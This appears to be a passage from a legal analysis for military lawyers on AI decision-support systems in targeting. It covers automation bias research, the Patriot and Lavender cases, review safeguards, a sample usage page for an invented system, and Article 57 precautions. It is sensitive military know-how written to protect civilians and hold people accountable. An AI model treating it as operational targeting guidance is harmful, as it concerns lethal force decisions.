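For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting AI-DSS and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect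 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Participants approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from software than when it came from an analyst, which is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. But this doesn't show that people catch the software's mistakes, since they might trust both sources too much. The participants also knew they were in a study, as a reader pointed out under Schneier's post. We can learn little from this kind of experiment about how an analyst decides on the two-hundredth approval of the night.

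In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked what shaped their trust in AI but did not observe how they used its advice. None of these experiments tested military lawyers, but there is no obvious reason to think they are immune to over-reliance.

### What to teach a commander

These results are a reason to be careful with short general courses on AI. An afternoon on neural networks might make an officer more confident but no better at spotting a bad recommendation. This risk is inferred from the curve, since nobody in these experiments took such a course. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also warn that automation bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

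The case for functional understanding is stronger. People who were good at identifying aircraft relied less on advice, and cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. The equivalent for commanders is knowing how the system they use confuses flour lorries with rocket carriers, and having seen it do so.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they fired, killing both airmen. Coco says the operators trusted the system partly because they lacked proper training. In April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot.

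Automation bias is only part of the explanation for the Tornado accident, which writers often cite as an example of it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated tracking and the friend-or-foe identification equipment failed, and the usual practice was to favour the automatic settings. The operators believed a missile was coming at them, and their organisation had taught them to trust the system. Urging them to be more sceptical would probably have achieved little while the settings, the training and the one-minute limit stayed the same.

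Kahn and colleagues write that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who chose those procedures. A lawyer who sees operators approving every recommendation should therefore check whether their orders encourage this before concluding that the cause is psychological.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that, according to their sources, Israel's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. The sources said staff often spent twenty seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

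The Israel Defense Forces denied the account. They called Lavender a database and said they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definition. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, says that only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military. Neither rule shows how long anyone spent examining a target in practice.

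Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. They write in a footnote, citing a later Washington Post investigation, that the early reports of approvals within seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because in both the important decision came before any analyst looked at the screen. According to +972's sources, the army had allowed staff to adopt Lavender's list without examining why the system had chosen each person. If so, spending twenty seconds on each target was a policy, and an analyst who followed it may not have been biased. If Kahn and colleagues are right, senior commanders had chosen how much error to accept. *Black Box Warfare* is consistent with the +972 report, because soldiers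 who are wary of software in an experiment may still approve its output quickly under orders.

### Rejecting a good recommendation

Distrusting a system can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

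People are sometimes right to reject a system's output. Coco gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The Israeli participants' hesitation may also have been sensible. If the software was less reliable than an analyst, or if they wanted more evidence when many civilians were at risk, they were doing what the duty to verify requires.

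Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion to AI advice was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all, and about 44 per cent of rounds, or about 519, came with AI advice. The comparison uses 516 trials, close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

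A lawyer's briefing should therefore cover what a system does well along with its failures. A commander who has heard only about the software's mistakes may dismiss it even when it marks a building as a clinic. Even a doubtful "clinic" label is a reason to stop and check, whereas a doubtful "rocket store" label needs more evidence before anyone attacks the building.

### Six remedies

*Black Box Warfare* tested one remedy on military personnel, which was to show explanations with the output. The explanations closed the gap between approvals based on the software and approvals based on human analysts, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluations. This reduced unwarranted distrust, but if the explanations increased acceptance of wrong recommendations by as much, they would lead to more wrongful strikes. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues write that explanations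 that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second Israeli experiment showed participants three points of source data, which an analyst could at least check.

*Forcing a judgment first* means the analyst records an answer before seeing the software's. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments did this, so the results can't show whether it helped. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently, which favours the idea. In targeting, the software has usually chosen which building the analyst looks at, so the first judgment isn't wholly independent. The analyst can still describe the original image before seeing the label and the score. People may then defend their first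 answer, so a disagreement with the software should lead to another look at the evidence.

Training with planted errors gives people practice at catching a system's mistakes. Lyell and Coiera found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy varied, which indirectly supports this kind of training. Warnings alone did not protect the pilots, which also suggests that officers need to see failures for themselves. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A planted error in a live target list could get someone killed, so planted errors should be used only in exercises or in a queue that has no connection to a weapon.

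A second reviewer who sees the same screen and the first reviewer's approval may add no protection, and each may work less carefully because the other is there. The aircraft experiments and the Israeli study tested individual decisions, and Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments with teams as a next step. To keep the two reviewers' mistakes as independent as possible, the second should see the original material without the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict. The second reviewer should also have the authority to stop the strike.

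The aircraft experiments partly tested the effect of showing uncertainty by describing advisers as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time under the first description and 4.6 per cent under the second. Young civilians, the comparison group, changed theirs at almost the same rate under both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Information about reliability therefore seems to influence people who know how to use it. However, the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the label misled the cadets. An uncalibrated score of 0.94 could mislead careful officers in the same way, so testers should check that scores are calibrated before a system displays them.

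*More time* is hard to assess from these experiments. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, but the researchers also varied how much of the aircraft they hid, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of a worse picture. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established by earlier research that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. But an analyst who spends five more minutes on the same image, instead of getting different evidence, may only become more certain of the same mistake.

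All six remedies depend on what the headquarters rewards. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether a force treats judgment as a duty or an obstacle. If a commander praises the shift that clears the most targets, a second reviewer will soon learn to review quickly.

### Habit and loss of skill

People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, which Coco calls skill fade. This makes overreliance harder to correct, because an analyst needs the skill to notice that the software is wrong. Someone who has spent two years approving the boxes that software draws around lorries may no longer be able to tell a rocket carrier from a grain tanker in a poor image.

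In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, extend the worry about losing technical skill to moral judgment. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom through practice in deliberating and acting. A commander who repeatedly defers to software, especially under time pressure, gets less of that practice. They think this can happen even if the software is accurate and reduces bias. They don't oppose its use, and they add that a commander who routinely ignores a helpful tool may lack prudence.

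This is a philosophical argument, and Ringquist and Thompson don't measure any loss. Software could have the opposite effect if it took over the counting of lorries and left officers more time to think about proportionality. But if the headquarters uses the saved hours to process more targets, each decision gets no more thought than before.

A unit can check whether its people are losing skill by giving analysts old cases every few months without the software's marks and comparing their answers with what was really there. It can also give commanders and lawyers target files without the ranking and recommendation, and ask them to explain whether they would attack and why. If their answers get worse from one test to the next, the unit should have them do part of the real work without the software.

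## Briefing the commander and advising during a strike decision

The lawyer in The Cove's scenario has thirty seconds to advise, which is enough time to ask one or two questions and hear the answers. The staff can't work out in that time what the software is for or when someone has to check it, so the lawyer and the commander have to settle both points before the operation starts.

### One page before the operation

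Once the lawyer has answers from the testers and operators, the lawyer condenses them into a single page that the commander reads and signs. The page limit matters because a duty officer may need to find a line at three in the morning. The page sets out what the system will do, what it won't do, and what it does only under stated conditions. The conditions usually take the most discussion because they require the commander to accept or refuse a risk. The page should also list any conditions that legal reviewers attached to the system. If there was no legal review, the lawyer and the test team propose the conditions and the commander decides.

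The page also needs a regular time for updates. Siegel reports in *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* that US Army Pacific opens every commander's update with a "data minute" on uses of generative and agentic AI. The Army wants the sessions to speed up adoption, but a minute is also long enough to tell a commander that the vendor has replaced the model.

The example below is for HAYRICK, an invented system, and is set in the town with the flour mill. It uses the illustrative error rates from earlier.

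> **HAYRICK: permitted uses in the town and the surrounding district**
>
> Version 3.2, installed 6 May. Page written 8 May by the task force legal adviser and the test officer. Expires 22 May, or at once if the version, the drone's camera or the area changes.
>
> **Purpose.** To find vehicles in drone video and flag buildings whose traffic resembles traffic at known rocket stores.
>
> **It will**
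> - mark cars, lorries and rocket carriers in video taken by day or night;
> - list buildings with heavy night traffic, with the times and images;
> - show the entry for each building in the building register.
>
> **It will not**
> - see inside a building or identify a cargo;
> - mark people, so a street with no marks may be full of them;
> - use intercepts or scouts' reports;
> - estimate civilian harm or decide whether a target is lawful.
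>
> **Only under these conditions**
> - Buildings in the town: use a flag to send a drone or a scout. Never use it as the only evidence for a strike.
> - Video more than six hours old: an analyst must look at newer video first.
> - Snow or heavy rain: ignore all building flags.
>
> **Errors here.** Of every 100 buildings it flags in the town, expect about 27 to be military and 73 civilian before review. It misses about 10 of every 100 military buildings. Nobody has tested what a score of 0.94 means here.
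>
> **What a mistake looks like.** Flour lorries appear as rocket carriers, often with scores above 0.90. The mill on the east road has produced four false flags since April.
>
> **Checks before a strike, and who may waive them**
> - Any building in the town: evidence from outside HAYRICK, less than six hours old. Only the task force commander may waive this, aloud on the recorded net and with a reason.
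> - Any target within 500 metres of a school, clinic or place of worship: the same evidence, a fresh look at the no-strike list, and a second reviewer who has not seen the score. Nobody in this headquarters may waive this.
> - Vehicles on open ground: an analyst looks at the original image. The duty operations officer may waive this for a launcher that our own troops can see firing.
> - Any building flag in the first 72 hours after an update: treat it as a building in the town.
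>
> **Questions.** Test officer, extension 214, 0600 to 1800. Night analyst, extension 220. If neither answers, do not use building flags.
>
> **Commander's signature and date**

A commander can change most of these lines. One who expects little fighting in the town might stop using building flags there, and one with plenty of drones might require video less than an hour old. If nobody has tested the system in towns, the line on errors should include that fact, and the conditions should be stricter. The page isn't working if it has expired and nobody has noticed, if it has grown to six pages, or if the operators have never seen it.

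### Rehearsing with a planted error

A rehearsal shows whether the staff will use the page under pressure.

1. The lawyer and an analyst take an old case with a known answer and change one thing. For the warehouse, they might give a seven-year-old register entry today's date, or add a second report that copies the first.
2. The exercise controller puts the file into a practice queue that has no connection to a weapon. Nobody else knows which file it is.
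3. The staff work through the queue at the pace they expect in the operation.
4. Observers note how far the false file gets and who asks about it.
5. The controller repeats the exercise with an error in a different place.

The planted error should be one the system could plausibly make. In Wong's *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, a fictional account of a headquarters using a language model, the model keeps confusing "delay", "disrupt" and "destroy", which are separate military tasks. Swapping one of those verbs for another in a draft order would be a good test, because the sentence would still read well.

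Catching one error doesn't prove much. A unit that catches only half of such errors will catch a single one half the time, but five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. If an error gets through, the staff should first look for the step that should have stopped it. A common and worrying explanation is that someone noticed the error but assumed a colleague had already dealt with it.

At least one rehearsal should take place without the lawyer. Smith writes in *Empowering Army Leaders* that brigade lawyers are rarely in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting, and that radio calls to them can give away a unit's position. He wants the Army to train leaders to apply the law themselves when no legal advice is available. He quotes a brigade commander who told his lawyer that he couldn't think of a single legal question he would have during the fight if the lawyer did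 the job properly beforehand.

Training leaders in the law is sensible, but they also need to know what errors an AI-DSS makes. A captain may know that a flour store is a civilian object but not that the software mistakes flour lorries for rocket carriers. Whoever receives the software should therefore also receive the page and its rules on checks.

### Standing rules and waivers

The Cove proposes two rules for units to adapt. The first is to flag any recommendation from a model whose training data is suspect, for example because a partner supplied it or because someone has recently updated the model. The flag changes the paperwork and the review afterwards but doesn't stop the strike. The second requires another officer's approval above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm. The unit decides that officer's rank and role, and how much delay the officer may cause.

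The flag would give the unit a useful record, but a record does not protect the people in the building. The flag would protect them better if it triggered a check before the strike, as the 72-hour rule on the HAYRICK page does. If the second officer's delay has a time limit, the procedure also needs to specify what happens when the time runs out. If the strike then goes ahead, an officer who is busy on another call has in effect approved it. It is safer for the strike to wait unless someone with authority waives the check.

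A headquarters shouldn't give the power to waive a check to anyone whose performance it measures by speed. A waiver lifts only the headquarters' own rule, not the legal duty to take feasible precautions, so a commander who waives the six-hour rule while a drone is free overhead still has to use the drone. If the commander waives the town rule every night, either the rule is too strict or the unit is attacking buildings it can't verify, and the lawyer needs to find out which.

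### When minutes remain

*Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys* (DiMeglio, 2013) describes a late-night telephone call that does not involve AI. A battalion commander tells the lawyer that a drone is watching three people dig beside a road. Insurgents bury bombs there, but villagers also dig irrigation ditches at night to avoid the insurgents. Civilian cars keep passing, no troops are close enough to check, and the diggers will probably leave within minutes. DiMeglio thinks a lawyer with only these facts could reasonably advise for or against an attack. Further information, such as the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) and the enemy's recent methods, might make the answer clearer.

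Suppose an AI-DSS labels the same video "bomb emplacement, 0.94". If the software saw only what the battalion commander can see, the label adds little, because farmers digging a ditch may well receive the same one. But if it has also matched one of the diggers' telephones to an earlier attack, that is new evidence, and an analyst should check the match. With a few minutes available, the lawyer can ask:

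1. "What do we have from outside the software, who saw it, and when?"
2. "What would this look like if they were civilians, and has anyone checked for that?"
3. "Who is near the target now, and when did we last look?"
4. "Does anything on the page rule this out or require another check?"
5. "Could we wait, look again or use a smaller weapon, and what would that cost us?"

When only seconds remain, the first and last questions matter most, and the adviser can shorten them to "What do we have besides the software?" and "What happens if we wait?" If the answers are "nothing" and "not much", the advice is to wait. If a patrol is watching a launcher fire and it will fire again in a minute, the decision hardly depends on the software. The decision is difficult when the software is the only evidence and the target is about to leave. Time pressure limits which checks are feasible, but it is not evidence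 that the target is military.

An answer that only repeats what is on the screen is a bad sign at this stage. An operator who responds to "What do we have besides the software?" with "It's at 94 per cent" either hasn't understood the question or has no other information.

### The Australian script

The Cove proposes a script of five questions, paraphrased in the table. The lawyer asks each question and the commander acknowledges it. The unit is meant to refine the questions, and the script supplements the lawyer's judgment.

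| Question | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Can we tell that this is a lawful target from evidence that doesn't depend on the AI? | Strikes based on the software alone | A second report that copies the first |
| Is the strike proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm? | A commander who hasn't weighed the harm | An estimate that is out of date or came from the same software |
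| Where did the data come from, and which warning flags apply? | Partner data, recent updates, unverified training data | A flag nobody raised; a system nobody tested in this kind of place |
| Do Australian rules of engagement permit this, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects? | Reliance on the partner's approval | Little, if someone has read the rules beforehand |
| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | A doubt that nobody has voiced | Nothing happens unless someone acts on the answer |

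The first question is the best of the five because an honest "no" should usually stop the strike. Adding "who saw it, and when?" would expose copied reports. The fifth is also clever, since people often sense a problem before they can justify raising it. But if the commander answers, "I'd ask whether the mill is working tonight," somebody should find out, even if that takes longer than ten seconds.

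The script has no question about alternatives. The law requires commanders to take feasible steps to limit civilian harm, but a commander could answer all five questions well without considering a smaller bomb or a strike after the flats have emptied.

It is also too long for the situation it was written for. The five questions contain about 76 words, which take about thirty seconds to say at 150 words a minute, so the lawyer in the scenario would use all the allotted time before hearing an answer. The fourth question can be dealt with before the strike, and the staff can settle most of the third at the start of the shift. That leaves the first, second and fifth for the decision itself, along with a question about alternatives.

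In The Cove's spoken exchange, the operator states the recommendation, score, model and data warning, and the commander acknowledges each by name. This would reveal that the model had changed since yesterday or that nobody knew where the data came from, but not that both sources were the same database entry. Saying "point nine four" aloud may also give an untested number more authority, so the operator should add what testing has shown, as in "point nine four, untested in towns". For urgent strikes, The Cove suggests shortening the exchange and having the commander sign a checklist of the same four items. A commander who acknowledges items before the operator has finished saying them is treating the exchange as a formality.

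### Tools supplied by a coalition partner

In The Cove's scenario, the Australian officer has to ask the lawyer during the ninety seconds whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. The lawyer should have answered that question before the shift. An Australian commander answers to Australian law regardless of who built the tool, so a partner's approval can be evidence but can't replace the commander's decision.

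The lawyer can ask the partner's lawyer what the word "approved" on the screen means. It might mean that an analyst has confirmed the location, or that a lawyer has reviewed the whole file under the partner's rules. The two lawyers should also compare their no-strike lists, because a building may be on only one of them, and compare how each force estimates civilian harm.

Information can also get lost between allies. CSIS describes a Maven feature that tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends them whatever is releasable. An allied lawyer may therefore receive a file with a source or caveat removed, and should ask whether the missing part would make the target more or less certain. *The 90-Second War*, published by The Cove, warns that American command systems will discard an Australian sensor's report as untrusted if it lacks the right data tags.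 If that is correct, an Australian drone could film children behind a warehouse without the footage ever reaching the American partner's screen. Australian staff therefore need to compare the recommendation with their own national reporting.

If the partner won't answer, the commander can treat the recommendation as a lead, obtain Australian evidence, or refuse to take part. The partner may then strike with its own forces. The lawyer should consider in advance whether Australia may continue to supply intelligence for that strike, because declining to carry out the strike doesn't end Australia's involvement.

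### Testing whether the pace permits review

Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A lawyer can test this for a particular headquarters with one calculation:

minutes per target = review teams on duty × minutes in the period ÷ number of targets

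CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *The 90-Second War* gives about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and calculates a maximum of 48 seconds of human review for each. That figure assumes that every target passed through a single queue, and several teams reviewing targets in parallel would have had more time for each one.

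| Review teams working throughout | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 900 targets in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 16 minutes |

No public source appears to give the number of review teams in the Iran campaign, so the table can't show how long anyone spent on a target there. Staff had probably also reviewed many of the targets before the war. An earlier review counts if someone has since checked that nothing has changed, so the calculation should include the time for that check.

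Each target would get 29 minutes only if all 20 teams worked throughout the day. If the teams split the day into two shifts, only ten would be on duty at a time, and each target would get about 14 minutes. Targets also arrive in bursts, so the busiest hour is a better test than the daily average. The headquarters may not have 20 teams at all. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps team that demonstrated Maven's speed had only 20 people. If four of them reviewed targets in two pairs around the clock, each of 1,000 targets would get less than three minutes.

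The result is of little use until the lawyer knows how long a proper review takes. The lawyer can time a team as it reviews ten real files, which includes opening the original reports and looking for evidence against the strike. If the average is 25 minutes per target, five teams working around the clock can review 288 targets in 24 hours. If the software sends them 1,000 in that time, they will skip some checks on most of the targets or all the checks on some.

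The pace of review may be too fast even if the calculation looks acceptable. Possible signs are a rejection rate that falls as the queue grows, or approvals that come at equal intervals however difficult the files are. For example, if the log shows that a warehouse beside flats took no longer to approve than a tank in the desert, it deserves a closer look.

### What to advise when there is too little time

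The lawyer should give the commander the figures and the choices. "At this rate each target gets seven minutes, and a proper check takes 25" is more useful than a general warning about speed.

The commander can reduce the number of targets, starting with those of least military value, or add reviewers who know the area. Sorting the queue can also leave more time for difficult targets. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets are armoured vehicles on open ground that take three minutes each to review. Five teams then have 24 minutes for each of the other 200. A person has to set the sorting rule and check samples from both groups, because software that mistakes a school for a barracks may also put it in the easy group.

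Defence Connect's *AI on the battlefield* quotes a recommendation to limit these systems to certain tasks, restrict their use where many civilians are present, and slow down military decisions. Restricting them near civilians is the easiest of these to defend to a commander, because the software can still work quickly on ships and tank columns. Slowing down can also lead to deaths if the enemy is firing, and a commander may lawfully accept fewer checks when more aren't feasible. But a headquarters can't easily attribute its haste to the enemy if it chose to process 1,000 targets on a day when 300 would have been enough.

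Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the question is how dangerously fast a force chooses to move, or whether it can safely go slower. The lawyer can ask whether the speed is a choice or a necessity. *The 90-Second War* acknowledges that neither the Pentagon nor Central Command has validated its ninety-second figure, which comes from analysts' projections. A unit that trains only for ninety-second decisions may get used to a deadline that nobody has imposed.

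### The lawyer's own use of AI

Lawyers under the same time pressure may want software to do some of their reading. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. This doesn't show that any lawyer relied on the result, but a lawyer who receives a target file with a paragraph on the strike's legality should ask who or what wrote it.

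The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that relying on AI to select or justify targets can lead to wrong outcomes even if people make the final decision. Having a language model draft the justification is particularly risky because it will produce reasons in favour of the strike. If the same model also summarised the intelligence, the justification may repeat any mistakes in the summary in more formal language. A lawyer who uses such a tool should at least ask it for the case against the strike as well, and write down their own view before reading either answer.

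Developers have also proposed software to help with legal review. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, and Alex Heit of the company VISIMO described one project to Federal News Network. With Air Force funding, they planned to train an AI on targeting packages, the sets of slides and images that lawyers review. The tool would pick out the most relevant information and mark steps as legally correct, and a person would then decide. The project had not yet produced a proof of concept, so there were no results to assess. Heit cited the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to a mistake in the coordinates. Software could be very good at comparing coordinates with a list of hospitals. But labelling the legal position "verified" encourages automation bias in a hurried lawyer, who is supposed to catch that bias in others.

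*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. How readily a model refused military requests poorly predicted how well it complied when it did answer. Newer models may score higher, and choosing an action in a scenario is a different task from reviewing a real file. Still, a unit that loses its connection to a large model and switches to a small one may get much worse legal analysis that sounds just as confident.

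Confidentiality limits which AI tools a lawyer may use. DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models*, an article for Air Force lawyers, sets out two tests. The Pentagon must have approved the system for the type of government information involved, and the system must keep the client's information confidential. A system can pass the first test but fail the second, for instance if other military users can see earlier prompts. The article mainly covers unclassified work, and for a classified target file the system also needs approval for that level of classification. DeLaCerda adds that lawyers may eventually fail in their duty of competence by *not* using these tools. That is plausible for searching a long set of rules, but much less so for deciding whether a strike is proportionate.

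Before advising on a strike, the lawyer should personally read:

- the original report or image behind each fact that makes the target military;
- anything in the file that counts against the strike, including an analyst's note of doubt;
- the date and assumptions of the civilian harm estimate;
- the exact rule of engagement that the commander is relying on.

If there is no time for one of these, the lawyer should tell the commander which one. A lawyer who can describe the software's summary of an intercept but not the intercept itself has begun to review the software's account instead of the evidence.

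### How to word uncertain advice

"No legal objection" can mean that the lawyer has checked the file and found it sound, or that the lawyer has had no time to find anything wrong. A commander who hears those words can't tell which. Good advice gives the conclusion first, then the fact it depends on and what would change it. For the warehouse, that might be:

- **Good evidence.** "You may lawfully strike. Two scouts watched rockets go in this morning, and I don't need the software for that."
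- **One untested source.** "We haven't verified this as a military target. All we have is HAYRICK, and it confuses flour lorries with rocket carriers. If the drone sees rockets at the loading bay, my advice changes."
- **An incomplete review.** "I've read the summary but not the intercept. If the summary is wrong about the delivery, so am I."
- **Evidence of protection.** "Don't strike. The register lists a clinic there, and nobody has shown that it has closed. On what we know, the attack would be unlawful."
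- **Lawful but unwise.** "You may strike now. I'd wait an hour for the flats to empty if the rockets aren't about to move." If waiting would cost nothing, this stops being a matter of prudence, because the law requires feasible steps to limit civilian harm.

Lawyers should avoid phrases such as "moderate legal risk" unless they explain them. The commander may think the lawyer is warning about criticism when the lawyer means that the strike could kill civilians.

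### What to record

An American air strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, he was the first civilian killed in strikes that the military acknowledged carrying out with help from AI. A senior official had spoken publicly about using AI to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. A headquarters can't find out whether the software contributed to a mistake unless it knows whether the software was used.

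The Cove suggests a review record that lists the model, its confidence score, the evidence used for verification and any data warning. The unit would pass these records up to the larger formation, which could then look for patterns. In an essay on accountability for military AI, Khachatryan also proposes that each system's logs list who is responsible for what, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source.

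The lawyer's own note should add what those records leave out: how long the review took, which originals the lawyer read, any contrary evidence, what the lawyer advised and what the commander decided. It should also name anyone who waived a check. Someone should save the screen as it looked at the time, because it may be impossible to reproduce after an update. The records should also include rejected recommendations, since without them nobody can work out how often the software is wrong.

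The record should also name the officer who adopted the recommendation. In Wong's story, the admiral says he will follow the recommendation of his planning team, whose members he can question about it, and points out that he didn't call it the model's recommendation.

None of this should delay an urgent strike. A recorded radio net can capture the advice, and the lawyer can complete the note afterwards, marking what they added. If 200 notes contain the same sentence about careful consideration, lawyers are probably filling in the form without doing the thinking it was meant to record.

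### When the commander disagrees

A commander and a lawyer may disagree about prudence, the facts or the law. If both options are lawful but the lawyer would wait and the commander would strike now, the commander's decision stands. If they disagree about whether a building is a clinic, the quickest way to settle it is often to ask the analyst who last saw the building.

If the legal question is unresolved, the lawyer can propose calling the senior lawyer at the next higher headquarters while the staff keep watching the target. A lawyer who believes the strike would be unlawful should use that word, give the reason in one sentence and ask the commander to hold. Softer language may lead the commander to think the lawyer only has reservations.

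DiMeglio explains that an Army judge advocate's client is the Department of the Army, not the commander, unless the Army assigns the lawyer to represent an individual. The lawyer can therefore take a serious disagreement to a higher headquarters consistent with the duty to the client. The lawyer should normally first tell the commander, who may also want a second opinion. The lawyer can also decline to draft or sign a document that describes the strike as lawful.

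American military lawyers generally have no veto, so a commander may go ahead against their advice. The lawyer should then record the advice and the decision at once, tell the senior lawyer if that hasn't already happened, and report a possible violation through the channels that Pentagon policy requires.

This is much harder for a captain to do if nobody has discussed it beforehand. Cohen writes that the conflicting expectations on judge advocates damage their mental health as well as their careers. At the first briefing, the lawyer can ask the commander, "If I tell you a strike is unlawful and you disagree, whom do we call?" Once they have written down a name and number, making the call is routine. The arrangement has failed if the commander asks one lawyer after another until someone agrees, or if the lawyer hears about difficult targets only after the strike.

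## When relying on a recommendation breaks the law of armed conflict

Whether a commander breaks the law by following an AI-DSS recommendation depends mostly on what people did before and during the attack. A commander who destroys a flour store on a recommendation hasn't necessarily broken the law, but even an attack on a rocket store may be unlawful if the staff skipped a check they could have made. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* gives the treaty's full text.

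### Article 57, duty by duty

*Constant care.* Article 57 begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations", which is broader than attacks. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that the duty applies throughout planning and execution, and that a higher risk to civilians calls for more care. With an AI-DSS, the duty covers decisions people make weeks before a strike, such as which databases to connect and what score triggers an alert. If the system has wrongly flagged the flour mill four times since April and no shift has told the next one, the headquarters has a problem with constant care before anyone proposes a target.

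*Verification.* Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides AI-assisted targeting into stages and argues that this duty applies at each one. In the warehouse case, people first decided that rocket stores are lawful targets, then chose to look for them with software instead of scouts, using night-time lorry traffic as the sign. The software then flagged the warehouse, and an analyst accepted the flag. When the target is a person, the staff must also find him, which can introduce further errors.

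Wolf's reason is that carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at another. He imagines staff who gather good evidence that a factory is military, and then order pilots to bomb from too high up to tell it from similar civilian factories. On Wolf's argument, having a person check every target, which armed forces often cite in defence of an AI-DSS, is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a headquarters that could easily have chosen a better sign than lorry traffic should have done so.

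The duty extends only to what is feasible, which means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf treats this as weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or real targets missed. Suppose a better set of signs for identifying targets would halve a system's false positives but take a month to develop. If 20 of every 100 people the system marks are civilians, the change would spare ten of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it would spare one civilian for every 200 people marked, and the delay may not be justified.

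To make this comparison, a force has to know its false positive rate, so Wolf puts measuring it first among the precautions in choosing signs. A unit that has never measured the rate will struggle to show that further checks would have been too burdensome. Wolf adds that if the rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits however great the military disadvantage of stopping.

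*Choice of means and target.* Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A program that proposes the nearest aircraft and the bomb most likely to bring down the roof has not searched for the option that would harm the fewest people. The duty also covers the time and place of an attack. According to +972 Magazine, Where's Daddy? alerted operators when a marked man reached his home, and the attack took place there. Wolf observes that this choice of location would appear to maximise collateral damage.

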